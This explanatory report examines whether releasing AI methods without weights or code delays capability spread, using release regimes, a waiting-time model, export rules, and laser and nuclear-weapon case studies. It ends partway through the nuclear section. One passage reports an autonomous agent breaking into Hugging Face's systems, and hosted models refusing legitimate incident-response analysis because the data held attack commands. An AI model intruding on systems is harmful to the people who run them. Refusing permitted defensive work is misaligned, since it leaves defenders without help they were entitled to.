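# Does withholding AI weights and code while publishing methods slow the spread of capabilities?

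## What is published, what is withheld, and what counts as slowing

In 2022 Google Research published a paper on a technique for cloning a visual style in AI-generated images but withheld the code, citing the risk that people would use such images to mislead. Within 11 days, one person had reproduced the technique on Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator, and posted the result online for anyone to use (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, *Democratising AI*, 2023).

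Google's choice to describe how it built a system but withhold the system itself is common in artificial intelligence. The description, whether a paper, technical report, pseudocode or tutorial, is the method. An artifact is something other people can copy and use directly, such as source code, a prepared dataset or a trained model. In a methods-only release, the developer publishes the method but withholds the trained model and the code. The question is whether such a release slows the spread of the capability to other people, companies and governments, and if so, by how much, for whom, and with what drawbacks.

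Some developers withhold artifacts to protect a business and some out of concern about misuse. Seger and colleagues give drug discovery as a case for the second motive, because few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from such a tool and others could use it to find new toxins. However, outsiders generally need access to a model to check it for flaws or adapt it to needs its makers never considered. Withholding also goes against the field's norms. In *The artefacts of intelligence*, a thesis that draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research, Shevlane (2023) describes open sharing of software as routine and expected. The thesis examines two exceptions at OpenAI, the gradual release of the language model GPT-2 and the release of GPT-3 through OpenAI's own platform, where outsiders could use the model without getting a copy of it.

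### What goes into a model, and how much of it fits in a paper

A large AI model is a program made of a long series of mathematical operations. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, briefly describes how one is built. Engineers design the architecture, which is the choice and arrangement of the operations, and write it as computer code. The program outputs nonsense until they train it. During training, they feed in large quantities of data while an optimization algorithm evaluates the outputs and adjusts the weights, which are the numbers that set how heavily the results of particular operations count. Training the most advanced models takes large clusters of specialized chips, and the calculation those chips do is called "compute".

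A paper conveys some of these ingredients much better than others. Equations and pseudocode can specify an architecture almost completely. A paper only describes the data, such as where the text or images came from, roughly how the developers filtered them, and perhaps how much remained, so a reader who wants the dataset has to assemble another. A paper can report how many chip-hours a training run took, but the reader still has to pay for their own. It may give the central algorithm but omit the thousands of lines of code that load data, divide work among machines and recover from crashes. Papers report some training settings but seldom describe the runs that failed, and they do not contain the weights.

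Of the things withheld, weights cost the most to replace. The bureau called them valuable intellectual property because basic architectures and supporting code are often either public or open to reverse engineering, which may be much easier than training a new set of weights. Copying existing weights, however, takes almost no effort. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article on China's proposed export controls. At two bytes each, they would come to 3.2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. But just holding them in working memory to run the model would take forty processors with 80 gigabytes each, so even a complete release is directly useful only to people who own or can rent such hardware.

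This makes the style-cloning case less dramatic. The person who reproduced Google's technique did not have to train a large image generator, because Stable Diffusion's weights were free to download. Google had withheld the comparatively small piece that went on top. That piece stayed scarce for about eleven days, which is a poor guide to how long anyone would need to rebuild a large model from its paper.

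### Four release regimes

Seger and colleagues describe a range of options, from full open-source sharing to models so closed that only a select group of developers may know they exist. Gated access, hosted access and downloads with some components missing fall in between. Most of the cases that matter for delay fall into four regimes.

- Method and artifacts. Researchers described the design of Stable Diffusion in a paper, and its code and weights are public. Its developer Stability AI lets anyone download, modify and build on the model, subject to terms of use.
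- Method only. AlphaFold 3, the protein-structure model that Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in May 2024, appeared at first without weights or code.
- Weights with part of the method. Anyone can download the full weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro from the model-sharing site Hugging Face under a permissive license, which makes it an open-weight model. Such a model usually comes without everything needed to make another like it. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese open-weight models, notes that few developers share their training data and training code as well.
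- Neither. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave test results and left out the model's size, its data, its compute and its training method.

A developer can offer hosted access alongside any of these. OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 while disclosing almost nothing about how it had built the model. Hosted access can spread capabilities because a rival without the paper or the weights can still collect the model's outputs and train another model on them, a practice called distillation.

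Material that a developer withholds may also become public. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to academic researchers and others whom it approved case by case. Seger and colleagues report that the weights leaked a week later and anyone could get them through a file-sharing network, which in effect made LLaMA an open-weight model. The label "method only" also covers documents that differ greatly in detail. Fifty pages of supplementary pseudocode and a four-page sketch both count, though the pseudocode leaves a reader with far less to work out.

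### Compared with what?

Whether a methods-only release speeds or slows the spread of a capability depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival laboratory would need 24 months to reach the capability on its own, nine months with the paper, and no time with the weights. Publishing only the paper would delay the rival by nine months compared with full release, but speed it up by 15 months compared with publishing nothing. Two people can therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the release slowed the spread, because they are comparing it with different alternatives.

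If another company posts an open-weight model of similar strength in the fourth month, the rival has a substitute, meaning any other system good enough for its purpose, and stops waiting. Withholding the weights then delays the rival by four months instead of nine. The paper doesn't shorten the wait, since the rival would have had the capability in month four without it. The wait is the shorter of the time it takes to rebuild the system and the time until a substitute appears.

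Even developers who publish nothing rarely keep everything secret. Selling a product shows that it can be built, and researchers who start from the same earlier literature sometimes reach the same idea independently. Both would shorten the 24 months in the example.

### Know-how that is unwritten and know-how that resists writing

A laboratory with the paper, the money and the chips may still need months to reproduce the work, because the paper holds only codified knowledge, which is knowledge written down in a form others can follow. It leaves out what Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, called tacit knowledge. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." His earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), uses the example of riding a bicycle. A rider who begins to tip to one side steers toward that side, and for a given tilt the curvature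 of the path must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and memorizing it does not teach a person to ride.

Harry Collins, a sociologist who had studied how laboratories learned to build a laser, thought the word "tacit" covered several kinds of knowledge, and he distinguished them in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Some knowledge stays unspoken only because of how people deal with one another. They may keep it secret, assume everybody knows it, or fail to guess that a reader will need it. Collins called this relational tacit knowledge, and somebody could in principle write down any given piece of it. Other knowledge is hard to write down. It may be a physical skill, such as balancing, or something people learn only by living among those who already have it, such as a native speaker's sense of what sounds right.

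Better documentation can convey only the know-how that could have been written down but wasn't. In AI this includes the cutoff for discarding low-quality web pages, the schedule for shrinking the steps by which training adjusts the weights, and the number of times the team went back to a saved copy after a run went wrong. An engineer could list these in an afternoon, and released code supplies many of them anyway because the program needs a value for each setting. It is harder to write down how to tell whether a wobble in the training curve will pass or ruin the run, or which small experiments will still hold at a hundred times the scale. People learn this mostly by working on large runs or next to someone who has, so a rival who lacks it would gain more from hiring experienced people than from reading papers.

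Someone who downloads a model's weights can run and adapt the model but gains little of the skill that went into making it, so they are only somewhat closer to building its successor. A methods-only release therefore prevents immediate use of the model while sharing the know-how that can be written down. An open-weight release with a thin technical report does nearly the opposite.

### Three measures of slowing

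Slowing can show up as lag, as friction, or in who obtains the capability. Lag is the time between one actor having a capability and another having it. Friction is the extra money, time and skill that actors need to replicate the capability because material was withheld, plus the added risk of failure. The third measure is how many actors succeed and what kinds of actors they are.

The lag before replication, the effort required, and the number of people who can use the result can change separately. In the style-cloning case, the lag was 11 days and one person could do the work. The number of people who could use the technique then jumped because that person released the code. A single replicator who publishes ends the delay for everyone else who has the hardware, whereas a company that replicates a system privately doesn't shorten the delay for anyone else.

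Which measure matters most depends on the danger being considered. The Bureau of Industry and Security's case for controls cited both foreign militaries' use of advanced AI and the prospect that models would help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction. A government can pay for a replication, so the useful measure for governments is the lag, while for lone individuals it is the number who gain the capability. A release policy might delay a well-funded state by a few weeks and still shut out thousands of people who could have run a downloaded model but could never have trained one.

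Lag is also easy to measure badly, because it can be measured only for groups that succeed. Groups that gave up, or never began because of the cost, have no completion date, so an average over known successes understates the effect of withholding. Secret successes bias the estimate the other way. Any measure of lag also needs to define success. Strictly, replication means building a system that matches another's reported performance without receiving its artifacts, but someone who wants only a usable tool may be content with a substitute long before anyone has achieved that.

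### Export rules that already draw the line

Two governments have written versions of this distinction into export rules, and both left already public models alone. The American rule of January 2025 would have required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any destination. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the rule did not control open-weight models. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, adds that it also exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than the most advanced open-weight model. The threshold would have risen with each stronger open release, on the sensible view that guarding weights achieves little once a substitute is public. On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it (*Department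 of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025, from the Bureau of Industry and Security). However, a mid-2026 review by the law firm Miller & Chevalier found that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry published draft controls that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The draft excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar routes. New open-source releases would qualify for automatic licenses, a commerce ministry spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). Foreigners could still use restricted models through apps and programming interfaces, but installing such a model on servers abroad would count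 as an export. According to 荣, the draft restricts the core technology of a large model if the model used at least 10^26 operations of computation, has at least two trillion parameters, or is among the world's ten most capable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is in the top ten but would be exempt because its weights are public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 would be restricted because it is closed and exceeds the size limit.

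## Theory: who is delayed, and by how much

People disagree about what AI developers should withhold, and their positions imply different predictions about releasing only the methods. If few people can rebuild a model from a paper, withholding the weights keeps the capability scarce. If a well-equipped rival lacks only the idea, publishing the paper lets that rival build the model. If someone else will soon release a comparable model, withholding the weights or the methods won't delay a capable rival for long.

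### Three predictions

Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) proposed that developers let people use a model without giving them a copy, so that users cannot escape the developer's rules by modifying it. Such rules work only while users cannot get a similar model elsewhere. In his thesis, Shevlane calls the barrier to getting one a "compute moat". When training a class of systems takes more computation than most actors can afford, the few developers who can afford it are better placed to decide who uses those systems and for what.

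GPT-3 seemed to fit, since one of his interviewees explained that its design and training closely resembled GPT-2's and that the scarce input was compute. If so, the GPT-3 paper revealed little. EleutherAI, a volunteer group trying to build an open equivalent, found the engineering manageable but was still waiting for chips in April 2021. Another interviewee put OpenAI's lead at "a year, at best", though the first expected such leads to grow as the cost of training runs rose from millions of dollars to billions. The research organization RAND also considered weights most important, calling them an AI organization's "crown jewels" in a report on how to protect them.

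Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that protecting methods was more urgent than protecting weights. He was thinking of the Chinese state, which can build its own computing clusters and so mainly needs to know what to run on them. He estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Two years of unpublished progress would then be equivalent to about ten times as much compute, and four years to about a hundred times. By comparison, he thought American chip controls raised Chinese laboratories' compute costs perhaps threefold. He thought stealing GPT-4's weights without the recipe would do little for China, and that laboratories needed to secure their methods years before they needed to secure weights to the same standard. He expected weights to become critical later, once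 a stolen model could do AI research itself.

A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), supports part of this. It distinguishes between the immediate capability that stolen weights give a thief and the "generative advantage" of a technique, which the thief can apply to one model after another. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Somebody who had obtained this technique before publication would have had no usable model, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on, provided they had the compute, data and engineers to train one. The advantage lasts only until others find the same technique, which may take weeks or years.

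Advocates of open release have often argued that withholding weights or code achieves little. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code partly because they thought malicious actors could easily build their own model (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*).

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made this argument more carefully in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They ask about marginal risk, the risk of misuse that open-weight models add beyond what closed models or older technology such as web search already allow. Their six steps are to identify the threat and who is behind it, establish the existing risk, establish the existing defenses, look for evidence that open models add to the risk, consider how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and state the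 assumptions. They checked seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

Kapoor and colleagues reached different conclusions in their two trial analyses. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because users can adapt an open image model to depict a specific person, non-experts can then operate it, and many such models run on a laptop or a phone. Whether existing substitutes make withholding ineffective therefore has to be assessed separately for each use. The judgment about software dates from February 2024 and applies to the models of that time. For most kinds of misuse, they concluded that existing research could not establish how much risk open release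 adds, which is a weaker claim than saying that withholding is futile.

### The Goldilocks zone

Much of the disagreement comes from writers having different actors in mind. Shevlane's compute moat keeps out the many who cannot pay for a training run, whereas Aschenbrenner worries about a government that can. Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to compare these actors. They argue that a publication benefits only actors in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Actors above this zone have what Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession, meaning that they would have acquired the knowledge without the publication.

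The edges of the zone depend on what the developer publishes. An original insight matters most to highly capable actors who fell just short of finding it. In the extreme "Einstein case", where only a handful of scientists could have had the idea, the zone has no upper edge and includes everyone capable of applying it. Code matters most to less capable actors, since a strong team with the paper could write its own. Weights matter most to actors who can't afford to train a model, and the number of such actors depends on the cost of training. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the compute to train Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices. Nearly all individuals and many university groups could not afford that, but a government easily could.

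A methods-only release is thus a good way to delay amateurs, who need code or weights, but a poor way to delay a well-funded laboratory that was stuck for lack of ideas. Amateurs may still gain the capability, however, because a paper published without tools often prompts further work that makes the technique easier to apply, as Google's style-cloning paper did.

Shevlane and Dafoe also think that, when deciding whether to publish, researchers should ignore the excuse that somebody else will publish soon anyway and ask instead what policy they would want the whole field to follow.

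### A race between routes

Nobody knows in advance when a rival will finish or when a competitor will post a substitute. The earlier example, in which a rival needs 24 months alone and nine with the paper, treated the dates as known. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats the waits as random and works out who gains from a release.

The first step is to assign each actor a constant rate, λ (lambda), at which it acquires an adequate substitute while the developer withholds the model. The wait then follows an exponential distribution, so the probability of still waiting after t years is exp(−λt) and the expected wait is 1/λ. At a rate of 0.5 a year, for example, the expected wait is two years, and the chance of still waiting after one year is 61 percent.

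An actor usually has several routes to a substitute. Commey lists independent development, theft, leaks, distillation, access bought through intermediaries, and releases by competitors or foreign laboratories. The wait ends when the first route succeeds. If the routes are independent, their success rates λ₁, λ₂, … add, because the probability that none has succeeded by time t is exp(−λ₁t) × exp(−λ₂t) × … = exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)t).

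Now suppose the developer releases the weights immediately, and let q be the capability's usefulness to the actor. The actor is then certain to have the capability at time t, whereas without release the probability would be 1 − exp(−λt). Release therefore adds an expected usefulness of q·exp(−λt) at time t. This gain shrinks quickly toward zero for an actor with fast routes of its own to the capability.

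Commey assumes, for illustration, baseline rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 a year for defenders, which give expected waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Nobody has measured how long either group takes, and the paper lists both times among the quantities needed for a real release decision.

The model is about whether to release weights and has no separate entry for a paper, but a paper is easy to add as another route. In this example, which uses invented rates, a rival laboratory can rebuild a new system from the published paper at a rate of 0.4 a year, distill it through hosted access at 0.6, or pick up a comparable open release from another company at 2.0.

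| Routes available to the rival (invented rates) | Total rate per year | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, distillation and open release | 3.0 | 4.0 months |
| Distillation and open release | 2.6 | 4.6 months |
| Paper and distillation | 1.0 | 12 months |
| Distillation only | 0.6 | 20 months |
| Paper only | 0.4 | 2.5 years |

When a rival can use every route, publishing the paper speeds it up by about 19 days, and withholding the weights delays it by four months compared with releasing them. By the end of the first year, this rival has a 95 percent chance of having a substitute, so releasing the weights would have added only 5 percent of q at that date. For a rival with only the paper, it would have added 67 percent of q.

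The paper matters far more if no competitor releases an open model, because it then cuts the rival's delay from 20 months to 12. This is why Shevlane and Dafoe's question about the whole field matters. A developer who publishes because a substitute is coming anyway is relying on another developer to supply it, and that developer may be reasoning the same way. Each may be right about its own release, even though the delay would be much longer if they all held back.

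### Where the assumptions give way

A constant rate means that a rival who has spent a year rebuilding a model is no closer to finishing than one who has just started. This assumption is reasonable for waiting for a leak but fits rebuilding poorly, because a team must assemble data, obtain chips and complete a training run, and cannot do all of that in the first week. Commey acknowledges that tasks done in sequence do not generally produce the exponential waiting times that a constant rate implies.

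Suppose that, in the invented example, rebuilding from the paper takes exactly 2.5 years, the same average as before, while distillation and the open release keep their rates. The paper now shortens the expected wait by about five hours instead of 19 days, because in more than 99 cases out of 100 another route succeeds before the rebuild is complete. A slow but dependable route adds almost nothing to faster ones. The exponential model overstates its contribution because it gives every route some chance of an early success.

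Rates also change over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continued, a training run that a group could not afford today would need about an eighth of the compute in two years. Delays also depend on effort. In Commey's account, actors choose to put more effort into capabilities they value more, so a developer can expect the shortest delays on the capabilities its rivals most want.

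Independence fails in at least two ways. A single event, such as a chip shortage, can slow rebuilding and distillation together, and can also delay the competitor whose open release the rival was hoping for. More important for a methods-only release, that competitor also reads papers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the paper raises the rate of open release from 1.5 to 2.0 a year. Without the paper, the total rate is then 2.1 a year and the expected wait is 5.7 months, so withholding the paper adds 1.7 months instead of 0.6. Treating the paper as a separate route therefore understates its effect, while treating the rebuild time as exponential can overstate it. Which error is larger depends on how many potential open releasers learn something new from the paper.

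The last assumption, that an actor either has the capability or doesn't, doesn't always hold, because a substitute may be good enough for one job and useless for another. Commey gives the example of a model that can find software vulnerabilities but cannot carry out an intrusion on its own. Hardware also limits who gains from a download. The Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized processors for its open-weight model Kimi K3, so a small hospital may gain nothing until somebody produces a smaller version.

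### When defenders wait longer than attackers

Defenders of computer systems include volunteers who maintain open-source software and small organizations with no AI staff. Few of them could steal a model, distill one or train their own. If sophisticated attackers can, they acquire the capability at a higher rate, and Commey proves that restriction then gives attackers more expected time with it than defenders, even after discounting the future. At the baseline rates, releasing the weights adds 0.39 of q for attackers and 0.50 for defenders at the one-year mark, if both find the capability equally useful. In the extreme case, where a hostile state already has its own equivalent, withholding takes nothing from the state and may deprive defenders of a tool.

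The result reverses when defenders are the faster group. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 3.7 times as much to attackers as to defenders after a year. The result can also reverse when the capability is much more useful for attack than for defense. In Commey's baseline, the capability is slightly more useful to attackers (1.10 against 0.95). At those values, release would add more to attackers for about the first seven months and more to defenders after that.

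An incident in July 2026 showed how a restriction can hinder a defender. An autonomous agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, and the company's response team wanted AI models to help analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. According to Commey, the hosted commercial models the team tried first refused because the material contained real attack commands, and the team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines. The obstacle was the hosted models' safeguards. This is one case without a comparison, so it doesn't show how often such refusals happen or how long they delay defenders.

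Access alone also doesn't protect people. Somebody has to test a software patch, distribute it and persuade people to install it. Commey makes the same point about Meta's argument for open models, that extra users add security only when they deploy it. Some weaknesses can't be patched. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited the habit of recognizing people by their voices, and giving everyone a speech model would not have fixed that. In other cases the main defender is a company such as Facebook, which employs many AI researchers and might well have made the discovery before any attacker.

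A developer can try to give defenders a head start by sharing the model with selected defenders first. This helps only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ and attackers find substitutes at rate λ, the defenders' chance of being first is at most μ/(μ + λ), however long the private period lasts. That limit is 72 percent at Commey's baseline deployment rate of 2.5 a year, and 11 percent with slow defenders (0.5) and fast attackers (4).

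Restriction may still be worthwhile where it delays defenders more than the most capable attackers, because it also delays less capable attackers. An opportunist with little money or skill can do almost nothing to get a substitute. The rate λ is therefore close to zero, exp(−λt) stays close to one, and release gives such a person nearly all of q at any date. Most people who make sexual images of acquaintances are in this group, and a lone individual looking for help with a weapon would be too.

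Releasing weights is permanent. Kapoor and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to open models, agree that a developer cannot revoke copies people have already downloaded. Nor can a developer take back a paper once rivals have read it. A developer that offers hosted access can still withdraw the model or narrow its uses if serious harms appear, as Shevlane points out in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*. A developer that withholds too much can publish later, although that does not make up for what users lost in the meantime.

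How much these considerations matter depends on the assumed values. Commey compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Permanent controlled access was the best policy in 18.3 percent of all combinations. It was best in 2.5 percent of those where opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 percent of those where it was in the highest. The overall figure fell to 7.7 percent with narrower ranges for the assumptions and rose to 32.3 percent with wider ones, so none of these percentages is the probability that withholding is right.

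## Case studies of lasers and nuclear weapons

The models in the previous section depend on how long a competent group needs to rebuild something from a written account, and the examples there used invented figures. Sociologists began studying this question in the 1970s by following how a small laser spread from one laboratory to another, and later studied nuclear weapons.

### Learning to build a laser

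The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser works with carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defense laboratory first got one running in early 1968 and kept it secret until 1970. In the summer of 1971, Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) draws on interviews at all seven and at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

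The laser was not large or expensive. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. The first journal article came out in June 1970, and about 13 papers citing it appeared every quarter. Yet Collins met nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting unpublished drafts and internal reports, though several people had tried. The laboratories that succeeded after the Canadians all learned through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges with a laboratory that already had a working laser.

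Some of the trouble came from scientists deliberately withholding information. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article was "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. Hosts seldom refused a visit, but some answered only the questions visitors thought to ask.

In other cases the builders didn't know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes people who worked from a circuit diagram. The diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams don't show how long the wires are. The builders naturally put a large, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made its wire to the laser too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the laser.

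Written instructions could also make the job look harder than it was. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and implied that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. One British group found this impossible. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly into shape by hand, an American group used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

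Go-betweens who had never built the laser themselves were little use. Two people described trying to learn from somebody like this who "had all the particulars", and both attempts failed.

The study was small, and Collins thought this new, experimental field probably suited his argument unusually well. Laboratories that could telephone a successful one also had little reason to keep working from papers alone, so the study doesn't show how long it would have taken to build a laser that way. One later article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university group set out to build from it, but first telephoned the authors to check the measurements.

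A British defense laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version of the laser, so secrecy could not have held them back for long. One British laboratory that failed to build the laser bought one instead. It then had a working device without having learned to make it, much like a company that downloads a model's weights.

### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

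A later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), found a much longer delay. It took about 20 years for anyone in the West to repeat a result from physicists at Moscow State University, who had measured the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire crystals. Q is higher when a crystal's vibration dies away more slowly, and the Moscow group reported values of up to 400 million. Before then, groups at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Australia had tried to repeat the result, but none had got above about 50 million.

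The Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The physicist returned in 1999, and after another week of work the group measured a Q above 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

The Russians had published a book that mentioned one of the tricks, greasing the thread that held the crystal, but no one could describe the right amount of grease exactly. The visitor sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, and the Glasgow team found by trial and error that grease from only some people's skin worked. They also learned to be more patient, because the visitor kept making tiny adjustments for days when they would once have accepted a reading after a morning's work.

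Collins attributes only part of the 20-year delay to missing know-how. Cold War isolation had left Western physicists unsure whether to trust the result, and some suspected that the Russians had special crystals. An Australian group also briefly reported its own replication in July 1999, so visits weren't the only way to succeed.

Collins suggested that papers should report how many attempts the first success took and how many it takes to succeed now. Readers who expect a quick result may give up too early or stop believing the claim. An AI paper could similarly report how many training runs failed in a sentence or two.

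### What weapon designers said they knew

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in a 1995 article, which was reprinted with few changes in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). In their view, the common claim that nobody can "uninvent" the bomb is true only if documents are enough to build one. If designers also rely on skills that they teach each other in person, those skills could die out after a long enough break, perhaps two generations, and anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of it.

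The first case is Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first nuclear bombs. By 1943 its physicists understood the basic idea, and several expected the rest to be easy. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the laboratory, had thought about six people could solve the theoretical problems. An early plan for the whole laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later it had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had not foreseen.

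The researchers also interviewed nearly 50 current and former members of weapons laboratories, about unclassified matters only. Designers said they used enormous computer programs to predict how a weapon would perform, but still needed judgment to know when to trust the results. They thought a good physicist needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. By one estimate, the United States had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of 80 around 1976. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic".

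These designers had a reason to stress judgment. Many opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and they said that judgment came from testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged this, but noted that the minority who favored a ban didn't deny the role of judgment, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have wanted to claim that their programs were enough. A more serious limit is that nearly all of these people had worked on sophisticated weapons, so their experience may be a poor guide to how much judgment a basic one requires.

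### How long later programs took

The history of later programs provides a check on the interviews. The dates in the table come from MacKenzie and Spinardi.

| Program | Began | First successful test | Years | Help with design from an earlier program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed documents from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
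| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | A few documents, little discussion |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | About 10 | Uncertain |
| Iraq | Mid-1970s | None by 1991 | – | Published literature, purchased software |

Every later program took longer than the American one, even though the later teams knew that a bomb was possible. But these times cover the whole program, including making the uranium or plutonium, which usually took far more people and money than the design. Urgency and budgets also differed. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore declined to estimate how long the design work alone takes.

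The Soviet program came closest to working from a published method. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of an American bomb. This was one of many such reports. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of reading notes on a history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes a Soviet physicist who found about 10,000 pages of intelligence reports in the safes after the war. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, decided to copy the American bomb as the safer choice. Officials questioned why he needed as many as 70 people to staff the design center, but he ended up needing many times that number.

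Khariton later said that his scientists had to repeat all the calculations and experiments anyway. He had an obvious interest in giving them the credit, and the documents did help by giving the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once. The four-year figure also starts with the all-out effort of 1945 and leaves out a smaller wartime project. Nobody can rerun the program without Fuchs, so the table can't show how much time he saved.

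Unlike the Soviet Union, Britain had people who had worked on the American bomb. More than 20 members of its wartime team had been at Los Alamos. They had to leave their written records behind, and a 1946 American law ended the collaboration, so they wrote a manual from memory. They hoped it would spare them most of the effort the Americans had needed. In 1944 planners had expected a postwar atomic research center to need fewer than 400 staff, but by early 1952 the program had more than 5,000, excluding industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons. The team set out to copy the American bomb but changed the design twice.

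Britain took a year longer than the Soviet Union to build its bomb, although the laser study would have led one to expect the opposite. Britain may have taken longer because it was spending less and other parts of its government were reluctant to release skilled staff. Even so, experienced people clearly didn't make up for a shortage of everything else.

Two cases come closer to separating the effect of design skill from that of material supply. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, opened in September 1952 with access to Los Alamos's documents and the national stock of material. Its first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed, and its first success came in March 1955. But Livermore made its task harder by choosing to try new designs instead of copying those of Los Alamos.

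The other case is Pakistan. American officials said that China had given it the design of a bomb China had already tested. Michael Aaron Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in a journal published by the CIA, adds that China reportedly supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. The Pakistanis still took several years to master the design, and Dennis concludes that China's help barely sped them up. If the reports are right, this is the best evidence that a tested design can leave years of work even when the main material is already available. But these are press reports about a secret program, and nobody knows how long Pakistan would have taken without the help.

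Iraq's program stalled even though it had money, computers, a thorough collection of published research and much imported equipment. By 1991 its designers had produced at least five designs, each better than the last, but had not finished one. MacKenzie and Spinardi stressed Iraq's lack of skilled people. Iraq also lacked fissile material, since Israel had bombed its reactor in 1981 and its uranium plants never reached the necessary scale, so the failure doesn't show which shortage mattered more. Libya tried to buy a complete production system from Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology abroad. The complete system doesn't seem to have arrived, and Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have operated it.

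Some of the history of nuclear weapons counts against the importance of unwritten know-how. Up to 1995, when MacKenzie and Spinardi published their article, every first test by a country other than the United States appeared to have worked, which would be surprising if success depended on skills that only experienced designers had. But North Korea's first test, in 2006, was much weaker than the country had told China to expect. The hydrogen bomb also spread faster than the atomic bomb. The United States took seven years to get from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union four, Britain five and China three, although France took eight. Each of the later countries already had an experienced weapons organization and knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, and under those conditions a country could move faster than the United States had.

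### Three physicists and the open literature

In 1964 Livermore started the Nth Country Experiment, named for the worry that some unknown number of countries would follow the existing nuclear powers. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* quotes its stated aim, to see whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design from unclassified material.

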